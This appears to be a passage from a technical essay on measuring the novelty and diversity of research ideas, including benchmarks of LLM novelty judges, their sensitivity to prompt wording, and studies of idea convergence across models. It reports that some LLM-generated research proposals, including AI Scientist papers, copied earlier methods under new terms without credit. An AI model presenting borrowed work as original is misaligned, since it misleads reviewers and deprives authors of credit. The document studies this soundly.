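| Same field, different methods | 0.7 | 0 |
| Different fields, same method | 0.3 | 1 |
| Different fields, different methods | 0 | 0 |

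For example, the first paper to apply a finance method in epidemiology would have a similarity of 0.3 to the finance paper that introduced the method, but 0.7 to every other epidemiology paper. If the pool contains at least ten epidemiology papers, they fill all ten places among its nearest neighbours, and the finance paper has no effect on the score. The mean distance is then 0.3, the same as for an epidemiology paper with an entirely new method, so the score doesn't reveal that the method was reused. This happens whenever w is above 0.5.

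Subtracting the field part from each embedding leaves √(1 − w) · m. Rescaling that to length 1 gives m, so the port and its source now have a similarity of 1.

However, two papers can use the same method and still test different ideas. Without the field part, the trial of fish oil for Raynaud's disease would match every other placebo-controlled trial, even though it tested a new claim.

The model is idealised. Real fields overlap, many methods belong mostly to one field, and the weight of the field differs from paper to paper. Unrelated papers also have a similarity well above 0, as the SPECTER2 average of 0.84 shows. Someone also has to work out which part of an embedding represents the field.

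Researchers have done something similar with simpler attributes. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes how to remove the directions in an embedding that predict where a text came from. After this removal, tweets and bills about US politics clustered more by topic and less by source. The method needs a source label for each text. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) tested three label-free methods on six collections of text. All three made the embeddings more useful on average, but a more flexible program could sometimes still recover the attribute they were meant to remove.

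Clues to a paper's research field would be harder to remove than clues to its source. If most papers that use a method belong to one field, erasing every clue to the field will also erase some clues to the method.

### Splitting an idea into parts

Another approach is to embed the parts of an idea separately. *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017) did this for product ideas, with one embedding for a product's purpose and another for its mechanism. A user could then search for the same mechanism with a different purpose, such as a kitchen-sink cleaner that also cleans windows. Applied to papers, that would be a search for ports. *Analogy Mining for Specific Design Needs* (2017) points out that a single overall purpose and mechanism may miss the part of a product that a designer cares about.

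Liu and colleagues represent each research paper with separate embeddings for its problem, method and findings. An LLM first extracts a short description of each from the abstract. The team retrained three copies of SPECTER2, one for each part, on pairs of papers from a collection of 259,340 on AI. Another LLM judged whether the papers in a pair had related problems, methods or findings. The training examples for the method model included pairs with similar problems but different methods, to teach it to separate them.

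To score a new idea, an LLM breaks it into a network of claims. For each claim i, the system finds the highest similarity to any earlier paper, sᵢ, and gives the claim a weight wᵢ that is larger if it connects many others:

novelty = 1 − (Σ wᵢ sᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

The team compared the results with expert novelty ratings of 93 research ideas. The correlation was 0.370, compared with 0.333 for SPECTER2 and 0.425 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rated the ideas directly. With so few ideas, the 95% interval around 0.370 runs from about 0.18 to 0.53, so the lead over SPECTER2 could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues argue that 0.37 is close to the practical limit, because two experts rating the same idea differed by an average of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.2's higher correlation suggests there is still room for improvement.

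In the failure Liu and colleagues describe in most detail, an idea applied probabilistic opinion pooling, an established way of combining several people's probability estimates, to question answering. Experts rated its novelty 5.67 out of 10, while the system rated it 9.79. The closest method the system found was from a 2015 paper on combining belief functions, with a similarity of only 0.635. Liu and colleagues blame terminology, since the older literature uses the name "linear opinion pooling".

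The training data may also have contributed. The collection covers only four AI categories, so much of the statistical literature on opinion pooling was probably missing. A training pair needed a direct citation and either ten shared references or ten later papers that cited both. A port and its source in a distant field would rarely qualify, so the method model was probably trained on few pairs of the kind it needed to recognise.

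Wu split papers in a similar way, using the full text of 105,082 economics articles from 1980 to 2020. An LLM condensed each article and then wrote five shorter descriptions: an overview, the topic, the question and conclusion, the methodology, and the theory. Wu computed embeddings and distances separately for each description, so a paper could be close to earlier work in its methodology but far in its question.

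Wu tested how well these distances predicted citations and disruption, not whether they matched experts' judgments of which papers were new. Distances based on methodology reduced the error in predicting citations by 5.0%, compared with 5.8% for the question and conclusion, and 9.9% for all five descriptions together. The methodology description includes the data source, so an old method can look newer when an author runs it on a different dataset. Because the pool contains only economics papers, a method borrowed from physics can't be matched to its source.

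### Matching words

Plagiarism checkers match strings of words, so they can miss a reworded idea. The LLM-rewritten NHANES papers, for example, got low similarity scores. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by an LLM. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased existing work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed significantly from it, and standard plagiarism detectors missed these documents.

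Word matching can still work well for finding sources. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which LLMs merged two to four papers into a new one, and teams had to find the originals among 100,000. BM25, a standard search formula that gives extra weight to rare words, found 58% of the sources in its top ten results, while an embedding model found 45%. The winning system used both and found 85%.

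Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest that word matching did well because technical terms often survive heavy paraphrasing. They had also selected the merged papers partly for recognisable traces of their sources, which may have helped word matching. On a second set without this selection, BM25 and the embedding model scored almost the same, at 55% and 53%.

This suggests that searching for rare technical terms could find some ports that embeddings miss, if the papers keep the method's original name. It would not help with opinion pooling, where the name had changed.

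### Extracting the slots

When the design of a template is already known, there is a more direct way to find copies. For each paper, a person or program records what fills each slot and then compares the records. Here are four invented examples that all use the same regression:

| Paper | Exposure | Outcome | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vitamin D | Depression | US adults (NHANES) |
| B | Serum 25-hydroxyvitamin D | Depressive symptoms | US women aged 20–45 (NHANES) |
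| C | Blood cadmium | Hearing loss | US adults (NHANES) |
| D | Vitamin D | Depression | British adults (UK Biobank) |

Once synonyms are merged, A and B have the same exposure and outcome in the same national population, so they are redundant under the rule that Maupin and colleagues used. C uses the same template with new variables. D applies the same question to another database and could be a useful replication. Comparing the slots shows exactly what changed, which the single number from an embedding comparison would not.

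Maupin and colleagues matched titles, which is a simple form of slot extraction. An LLM could instead fill in the slots from abstracts, as Liu and colleagues use one to extract problems, methods and findings. Researchers would need to check its accuracy against hand-labelled papers, because one missed synonym can make a repeat look like a new pair.

Slot extraction cannot discover an unknown template. In the eight papers on male and female authorship, someone would have to notice the shared design before anyone would create a slot for the medical topic. Embeddings can help find templates, since a dense cluster of papers by unconnected authors is a good place to look. A person can then read a few of the papers, define the slots and use extraction to count the rest.

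## How well do novelty measures and judges perform when tested?

Automated research systems can propose ideas that fit no known template, so their developers usually let an LLM decide whether an idea is new.

### How the checks work

The AI Scientist checks whether an idea is novel by having an LLM search Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The LLM writes a query, reads the results and tries another query, for up to ten rounds. It then labels the idea novel or not novel.

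In *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, Lin, Peng and Fang present RAG-Novelty, which uses an LLM to rate a paper's novelty from 1 to 10. The program retrieves the ten earlier papers with the most similar abstracts. In the version that Liu and Zhai tested, the LLM is given the paper's own title and abstract, but only the average similarity and average date of the ten earlier papers. A later average date counts as a sign of novelty. Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 15,000 pairs of papers published years apart. The later paper in each pair counts as the more novel one, so an NHANES paper from 2025 would automatically rank above one from 2015.

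NovaScore splits a paper into individual claims. For each claim, it retrieves similar claims from earlier papers, and an LLM decides whether those earlier claims already imply the paper's claim. The score is lower when earlier papers cover more of the claims.

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto rank ideas in a five-round tournament in which an LLM compares two proposals at a time. After the first round, proposals are paired with others that have similar records. The LLM predicts which of the two a top conference accepted, so novelty affects the ranking only if it affects that prediction.

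OpenNovelty searches for earlier work on each of a paper's contributions, checks whether that work refutes the claim to novelty, and writes a report citing the evidence. This takes a lot of computation, about half a million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) per paper.

### A benchmark that needs no novelty ratings

Liu and Zhai compared ten systems without asking anyone how novel a paper is. They changed the reference pool and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. The tests follow from three axioms:

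- **Redundancy:** the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- **Relevance:** the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- **Time:** the score should fall as the pool moves later, because newer work has had more chance to use the same ideas.

The researchers chose ten research tasks in AI, such as code generation and drug discovery, and drew 100 papers from each. Each paper's pool consisted of earlier papers on the same task. To test redundancy, they added to the pool an exact copy of the paper, a paraphrase, or only some of its claims. To add only some claims, they had an LLM extract about seven from the abstract and reword them, then appended each one they used to the abstract of a different paper in the pool. In the mildest version, they added a quarter of the claims, or about two sentences.

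The table gives the percentage of papers whose score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, and a score that moved at random would pass half the time.

| Change to the pool | Minimum distance | Relative density | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 99% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 97% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
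| Spread a quarter of the claims over the pool | 66% | 53% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Switch to papers on a distant task | 100% | 99% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Remove the papers it cites | 59% | 79% | 38% | 64% | 23% |
| Switch from the newest earlier papers to later ones | 42% | 36% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

The two embedding measures from the previous section caught nearly every copy and paraphrase, while the more elaborate LLM checks missed many. RAG-Novelty's score stayed the same for 53% of papers after the researchers added an exact copy, and rose for 19%. Much of this is because RAG-Novelty averages similarity over the ten nearest papers, so one copy changes the average only slightly. If the average is 0.70 and a copy with a similarity of 1 replaces a paper at 0.65, the average rises only to 0.735. The prompt also labels the average "higher is better", which may raise the novelty score when it should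 fall.

The failures of the minimum distance and the AI Scientist judge differ more than the percentages suggest. When a quarter of the claims were planted, the minimum distance fell for 66% of papers, stayed the same for 34% and rose for about 1%. It often misses scattered claims, but when it changes, it almost always changes in the right direction. The AI Scientist judge's score moved in the right direction for 50% of papers and the wrong direction for 49%, which is no better than chance.

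OpenNovelty gives no score, so Liu and Zhai checked whether its report identified the planted text as earlier work, using 50 papers from each of two tasks. OpenNovelty identified every exact copy, 96–100% of paraphrases and 76–78% of claims scattered across the pool, and it raised no false alarms in 99 unaltered pools. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that an LLM can find scattered claims if it checks each contribution against specific papers.

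The tournament did badly because a paper's rank worsened when any new paper joined, whether or not it was a copy. In code generation, the average rank went from 11.9 to 13.0 when a copy joined, and to 13.6 when an unrelated paper joined instead.

The AI Scientist judge ran on GPT-4o mini, NovaScore on GPT-5 nano and RAG-Novelty on GPT-5 mini. These are small, cheap models, and stronger ones might do better with the same instructions. But a stronger model couldn't recover the details RAG-Novelty leaves out, and OpenNovelty got its good results with GPT-5 mini.

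Liu and Zhai also adapted some systems to fit the benchmark, which could make those systems look worse. SemNovel, another embedding measure, places papers on a two-dimensional map and scores them by their distance from their neighbours. It passed the distant-task test for only 5% of papers when the researchers drew a new map for each pool, but for 99–100% when they used one fixed map.

### Real predecessors and later work

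The relevance tests become harder as the change to the pool gets smaller. Every embedding measure in the table detected a switch to a distant task, but when the researchers removed the work each paper cites, the minimum distance rose for only 59% of papers. For nearly all the others it stayed the same, because it changes only if the single nearest paper is removed.

The measures did worse when tested on real disputes. Liu and Zhai took 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work, and scored each paper with and without that work in the pool. A measure passed if including the work lowered the score. Minimum distance fell in 25% of cases and never rose, and relative density fell in 34%. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in 47, so its 24% pass rate looks like chance. Averaging over about 20 neighbours would bring the named work into the score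 in more than half the cases.

No system reliably gave a paper a lower novelty score against later literature than against the newest earlier papers. The test assumes that the later papers had taken up the paper's ideas, which is questionable. They typically covered only the next 232 days, and only 22% of the tested papers were cited by any of them, so many ideas had probably not spread yet. Liu and Zhai repeated the test on that 22%, and the systems still did no better than chance, although a later paper can cite an earlier one without repeating its idea.

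Liu and Zhai point out that the minimum distance tends to rise when the comparison is with either much older papers or later ones. It may therefore reflect changes in how researchers write.

A measure could pass all these tests, with its score moving correctly whenever the pool changes, and still rank papers badly against one another. Finding an earlier work in the whole literature would also be harder than finding one in these pools, which contain only one or two thousand papers.

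### Why human ratings are a weak yardstick

Comparing a measure with expert ratings seems more direct. RAG-Novelty does extremely well on this test, which is a reason to distrust it.

Liu and Zhai selected 200 ICLR papers on which the reviewers agreed, half with very high ratings for technical novelty and half with very low ones. RAG-Novelty's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, and no other system reached 0.2. However, RAG-Novelty usually failed to react to an exact copy.

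To find out why the LLM did well, they paired each paper with the retrieval summary of a different, randomly chosen paper. The correlation barely changed, at 0.68, so the LLM was evidently judging the title and abstract and ignoring the comparison with earlier work. Its scores also predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper, with an AUROC of 0.83. Because the reviewers' novelty ratings almost coincide with acceptance, a judge that recognises generally good papers will appear to recognise novel ones.

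Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared for every system. Liu and Zhai take this as further evidence that the scores had been tracking acceptance, but it is weaker evidence than the swap. Only one of the 89 accepted papers in the sample came from the low-rated half, so even an excellent novelty measure might have shown little correlation.

The same problem affects RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas whose labels come from ICLR's novelty ratings. On this benchmark, LLMs often gave reasons similar to the experts' but failed to turn them into accurate verdicts. *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced NovBench, which evaluates the text of an LLM's novelty assessment. A well-written assessment can still miss the one earlier paper that shows the work isn't new.

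Bo Jiang's HindSight (2026) instead evaluates LLM-generated ideas by their future impact. This avoids relying on reviewers' impressions, but it doesn't measure novelty, and a templated paper can do well if it appears in a popular field.

### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

A competition launched in September 2025 collected expert ratings on a much larger scale. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. Thirty teams built tools to predict the ratings. The organisers let the experts decide what counts as novel, so a new theory, a new dataset or a new combination of old ideas could qualify.

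The winner was LENS (LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance), from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. As Demes (2026) explains in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, an LLM reads the paper and some of the works it cites, then reconstructs what the field knew at the time and which questions were open. It then collects and weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty. LENS produces a score from 0 to 100, an interval that expresses the model's confidence, and a written justification.

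LENS ranked first on most criteria and won £300,000 for further development. Neither Anajama nor Demes gives a figure for how closely LENS matched the experts, and ranking first among thirty entries does not by itself show that it is accurate. Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit, one of the organisers, said software can detect the experts' consensus "more reliably than a given human can detect it". This is plausible even if the software is imperfect, because a single expert's rating is noisy.

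The noise also makes the benchmark harder to interpret. With about 1.1 experts per paper, most papers had only one rating unless many experts rated several. The experts had the full text and were not deciding whether to accept the papers, which may have helped them judge novelty separately from quality. But someone who admires a published paper may still be inclined to call it novel.

Judging from its design, LENS may be weak at assessing ports. It reconstructs the state of knowledge from the works a paper cites. If the paper borrows a method from another field without citing its source, LENS has to rely on the LLM's prior knowledge of that method.

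### How wording changes the verdict

A judge that agrees with experts on average is still of little use if small details of the prompt change its verdict. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs for this sensitivity, three from the Claude series and three from the GPT-5 series.

The test used submissions to ICLR 2026. The novel group consisted of accepted papers that were among the highest-rated in their area, and whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel group had the opposite profile. In a second version, ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of a research area, replaced the less novel papers.

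One prompt included a statement that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, followed by the question of which was which. Another contained only the question of which idea was novel. When the test included AI-generated ideas, removing the statement about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On human-written papers alone, the same edit lowered accuracy by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but by about 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing a judge on published papers can therefore give a false impression of how stable it will be on AI-generated ideas.

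The accuracy figures depend on imperfect labels. The novel papers were accepted and highly rated, so a judge could again succeed by recognising quality. Sternlicht and colleagues also assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the top papers. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from people chose the human paper every time, but that is a small check. The instability doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

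The researchers gave the judges five related abstracts for each idea, which helped some models but left others unchanged or slightly worse. One judge had agreed with the reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but after it was given one paper on each concept, it dismissed the combination as a mixture of existing ideas. Anyone who dismisses combinations because their parts already exist will reject many good ones.

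Two specialised checks, including the AI Scientist's, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt on a 100-point accuracy scale and cost up to 32 times as much. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78 with unlimited web searches. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with the standard setup, at a tenth of the cost.

Whether one AI system's ideas are judged more original than another's can depend on how the judge is prompted. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models in the same family. Changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and shifted the stronger model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points.

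Authors' wording may influence judges as well. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of 99,245 articles from a UK research assessment for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. Articles with such a phrase received higher quality scores from ChatGPT, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, because authors with something new to report are also more likely to say so. Comparing scores for otherwise identical abstracts with and without the phrases would show whether the wording itself has an effect.

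LLM judges may also be too generous to ideas from other LLMs. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers and had models generate alternatives from the same background literature. LLM judges preferred the generated questions, but human experts preferred the papers' original questions and found many of the generated ones narrow or too closely tied to a single earlier paper.

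The scoring may explain part of the judges' preference for generated questions. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the best of five generated questions with a single question from the authors, each scored from 0 to 3. A judge that assigned these scores at random would still score the best generated question higher 68% of the time. The experts' complaint about narrow questions is more informative, because the judges often missed this fault unless the researchers asked about it directly.

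### Searching for hidden copies

Human experts can also miss copying if they aren't looking for it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that experts rated LLM-generated proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their 13 experts to assume that each document copied earlier work. The 50 documents were four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published, ten papers from the AI Scientist, and 36 new proposals.

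The experts initially judged that 18 documents, or 36%, copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24%. The confirmed cases included two of the four published examples and three of the AI Scientist's ten papers.

One of the examples proposed a way to estimate how uncertain an LLM is about its answers. Its method matched that of a published paper step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the original called a weighted adjacency matrix. The reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the match.

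Experts were told to presume copying, which may have led them to overestimate it. Authors may also be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's, but in four cases they lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. Gupta and Pruthi did not run the same search on human-written proposals, so the 24% figure doesn't show that LLMs copy more than people do.

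They also tested whether software could find copies. GPT-4o wrote disguised versions of 480 papers, and two LLMs tried to detect them in three ways:

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only the copy | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they were given the source. If they recognised it equally often after finding the source themselves, their searches found it in roughly 58% and 77% of cases. Finding the earlier work was therefore a major obstacle. Gupta and Pruthi tested OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, on 36 copies, and neither caught any.

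Every document in that test was a copy, so a detector that labeled everything a copy would have scored 100%. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests several checks on 380 disguised copies of published work and, for comparison, on 400 ideas that researchers later published.

| Check | Copies caught | Later-published ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov, the study's own system | 367 of 380 | 1.5% |
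| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 3.8% |
| A check modelled on OpenNovelty | 379 of 380 | 11.5% |
| Reject if any central claim appears in earlier work | 380 of 380 | 56.8% |

False alarms can make most of a rule's rejections wrong. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 ideas are copies, the same share as in Gupta and Pruthi's sample. ClaimNov would reject about 232 copies and 11 new ideas, so 95% of its rejections would be correct. The last rule would reject all 240 copies but also 432 new ideas, so only 36% of its rejections would be correct.

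Like the judge that dismissed a combination of two known concepts, that rule fails because new ideas often contain central claims that someone has already made. When the researchers removed the source of each copy from the pool, the rule still rejected 197 of the 380 proposals, so many of its apparent successes did not depend on finding the source.

ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did much better than Gupta and Pruthi's search-based detectors. But their task was easier in one respect, because the copied source was always in the pool when the researchers counted the copies caught, and a real search may never find it.

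### Moving a method to another field

None of the main tests above directly puts the same method in a different field. Liu and Zhai's relevance axiom assumes that a distant field contains little of relevance, so a paper should look newer when compared with it. But if a paper ports its method from another field, the distant field may contain the source. Only 0.06% of the citations in their papers led to the distant pool, so this hardly affects their results, but the low share also means that the benchmark has few ports to test.

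In an experiment in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026), an LLM proposed methods for 30 problems using papers from the same field, relevant papers from other fields, or a random mixture. An LLM judge that could search the literature chose methods based on other fields more often than methods based on the same field, but it showed no clear preference between relevant and random papers. The average novelty ratings were also close, at 4.07 for the same field and 4.13 for both of the others. With 30 problems, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the judge may have been rewarding unfamiliar material whether or not it suited the problem.

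*Same Problem, Different Field* (2026) comes closest to the missing test. It reduces each paper to a "fingerprint", a description of its computation without the vocabulary of its field. For each of ten papers, an LLM wrote one version that changed the field but kept the computation, and another that kept the field but changed the computation. The fingerprints followed the computation, while embeddings of the abstracts did not. Among pairs of papers from different fields ranked by fingerprint, LLM judges considered 8 of the top 30 unlabelled pairs to be real matches, compared with none of 30 random pairs.

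This suggests that software can find some ports that ordinary embeddings miss. But ten papers are very few, 22 of the top 30 pairs were not real matches, and the experiment tested a search method, not a novelty score.

Liu and Zhai's approach could be extended to test the scores themselves. Take a finance paper P and rewrite it as an epidemiology paper P′ that uses the same method. Then score P′ against a pool C′ of epidemiology papers, once with P added and once with Q, a finance paper that uses another method. A measure that recognises the reused method should give:

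s(P′, C′ ∪ {P}) < s(P′, C′ ∪ {Q})

Comparing P with Q matters because adding any finance paper might change the score. In the previous section's simple model, P′ has a similarity of 0.7 to the other epidemiology papers, 0.3 to P and 0 to Q. Neither finance paper is its nearest neighbour, so the minimum distance would be the same whichever one was added, and the measure would fail this test.

Researchers would still have to decide how far the score should fall, and existing judges follow opposite rules. The prompt in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) counts a method as novel if nobody has applied it to the biomedical problem in question, and explicitly disregards earlier uses in fields such as climate science or finance. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), which concerns finding ideas that could move between fields, uses a stricter standard. Its judge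 has to match the parts of the two problems and show how the borrowed idea helps, and adopting a tool unchanged does not count. If an epidemiologist were the first to run a standard finance program on hospital data, the work would count as novel under the first rule but not the second.

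## How many different ideas does a large body of work contain?

A novelty score applies to one paper at a time, so a collection can be repetitive even if every paper in it scores well. If a hundred teams submit the same new idea in the same week, each paper may be new compared with the published literature, but together they contain one idea. To measure how many ideas a collection contains, researchers have to compare its papers with one another.

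### Entropy and the effective number

One way is to sort the results into method families, categories of approaches that share one core mechanism, and see how evenly they are spread. Shannon entropy measures this in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of results in family i. The entropy is zero when all the results are in one family and highest when every family has the same share. Eight equally common families have an entropy of 3 bits.

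Bits are hard to picture, so researchers often convert the entropy H into an effective number of ideas, 2^H. This is the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy.

Suppose 93 of 100 results belong to one family and the other seven belong to seven different families. The large family contributes 0.93 × 0.105, or about 0.10 bits, to the entropy. The seven small families together contribute 7 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.46 bits. The entropy is therefore 0.56 bits, and the effective number of families is about 1.5. An author could truthfully report eight families, but the results are only about as varied as 1.5 equally common ones. The same calculation works for the methods that automated alignment researchers propose in a run.

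Ecologists, who use the same arithmetic for species, have a more general formula called the Hill number:

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

A higher q gives more weight to common families. With q = 0, the formula counts the families and gives 8. As q approaches 1, it gives the entropy-based figure of 1.5. With q = 2, it gives 1.2, based on the chance that two results drawn at random (with replacement) share a family, which is 87% here. The best choice of q depends on the question. For example, q = 0 is useful for finding out whether anyone tried a rare approach at all.

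Very different collections can have the same effective number. A collection split 87 to 13 between two families also scores about 1.5, so it helps to report the share of the largest family as well.

The effective number also depends on how someone groups the same 100 results into families. If a reader puts the seven unusual results into one family called "other", it falls to 1.3. If a specialist instead divides the 93 similar results into three equal subfamilies, it rises to 4.1.

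### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng avoided categories altogether in *The Vendi Score* (2022). Their measure needs only a similarity for every pair of items, such as the cosine similarity of two embeddings. For n items, the similarities form an n × n grid with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the grid by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of the family shares:

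Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Roughly speaking, a group of near-identical texts produces one large eigenvalue, while a text unlike any other produces an eigenvalue of 1/n. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar.

If two of three research proposals have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and the third has a similarity of 0 to both, the eigenvalues are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the score is 2.3. An analyst using categories would have to count either two ideas or three.

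*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains how the two approaches are related. Hill numbers require the share of each category and ignore similarity between categories, while Vendi scores require similarities but no shares. When items have a similarity of 1 within a family and 0 between families, the two measures give the same value, so the collection of 100 results again scores 1.5.

Embedding models rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of 0, and this can make the Vendi score far too low. If 100 proposals contain 100 different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is 7.2. At 0.84, the average similarity that SPECTER2 gave to unrelated research problems, it is 3.2. A low Vendi score may therefore reflect the embedding model more than the ideas. Comparing two collections of the same size and type, with the same model, is safer than interpreting one score by itself.

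### Estimating ideas that have not appeared yet

A sample of an AI system's proposals may miss ideas that the system would produce if it continued. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a limited number of sightings.

Suppose an AI system makes 200 proposals and a researcher sorts them into 60 clusters of similar ideas. Forty clusters contain one proposal and ten contain two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal is new is the number of clusters seen once, f₁, divided by the number of proposals:

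f₁ / n = 40 / 200 = 0.2

The last proposal to arrive is new only if no other proposal shares its cluster. This is true of 40 of the 200 proposals, so if the last to arrive were chosen at random, it would have a 20% chance of being new.

The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total number of ideas also uses f₂, the number of clusters seen exactly twice:

60 + f₁² / (2f₂) = 60 + 1,600 / 20 = 140

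The system may therefore be able to produce about 80 more ideas. If most of the rare ideas had already appeared, more of them should have appeared twice. The estimate is usually too low when some ideas are extremely rare, because a sample provides little evidence of them.

Both estimates assume that each proposal is an independent draw from a fixed range of ideas. They can be inaccurate if the system reads its earlier proposals to avoid repeating them, or if someone changes the prompt halfway through. They also apply only to the ideas this system would produce under the same conditions, not to all the ideas possible in a field.

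Small sorting mistakes also matter, because both formulas rely on the rarest clusters. If ten of the 40 proposals that are alone in their clusters are really rewordings of common ideas, the estimated total falls from 140 to 95.

### How the threshold changes every figure

If software sorts the proposals, someone has to choose how similar two of them must be to share a cluster. The table shows how the example might change with a lower or higher threshold. The counts are invented, and each row covers the same 200 proposals.

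| Threshold | Clusters | Seen once | Seen twice | Effective number | Chance the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 26 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 0.06 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 29 | 0.20 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 90 | 20 | 88 | 0.45 | 323 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the system seems to have produced nearly all the ideas it can, but at 0.9 little more than a third. Because the estimates of unseen ideas depend on the threshold, they can't serve as an independent check on it.

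The number of ideas counted also depends on the clustering method. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, applied three methods to the same 2,150 metaphors about time, written by 43 language models. One method produced at least 42 clusters, another produced five, and the third suggested four.

### What happened to 4,000 research ideas

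Thresholds were central to an influential early result on AI and research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, including coding, safety and mathematics, hoping to find a few excellent ones. The prompt included ten relevant papers, the titles of all the earlier ideas, and a request to avoid repeating those ideas.

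They then converted each idea into an embedding with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were not duplicates. New batches contained fewer and fewer non-duplicates, and the running total eventually levelled off.

Si and colleagues chose the threshold by reading pairs of ideas, but a new idea is still more likely to be falsely matched as the pool grows. If one in 1,000 pairs of different ideas passed the threshold by mistake, independently of the others, a new idea compared with 3,000 earlier ones would have only a 5% chance of being counted as new. The count of distinct ideas would then level off even if the model never repeated an idea.

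Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and the model probably did repeat itself a great deal. The example shows only that 200 is not a reliable count of its ideas. The count can also depend on the order the ideas arrived in. Suppose A resembles B and B resembles C, but the similarity between A and C is below the threshold. Only A survives if the order is A, B, C, but both A and C survive if it is A, C, B.

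The low survival rate is consistent with the finding that experts rated the system's ideas as more novel than human ones. The experts judged a small selection of top-ranked ideas individually, so they would not have seen how often the rest repeated one another. The model dates from 2024, so the 5% figure is not a guide to what current systems can do.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

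Using several AI models adds variety only if the models differ from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave 25 language models the same open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model, or 1,250 per request. They then picked out the 50 answers most similar to one another.

If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 answers would come from one model. On average they came from about eight models, and for some requests from more than ten. Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that models converge. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that 50 answers chosen at random would come from about 22 models, so the average of eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

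Answers from a single model were also alike. Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between these answers was above 0.8 for 79% of requests. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

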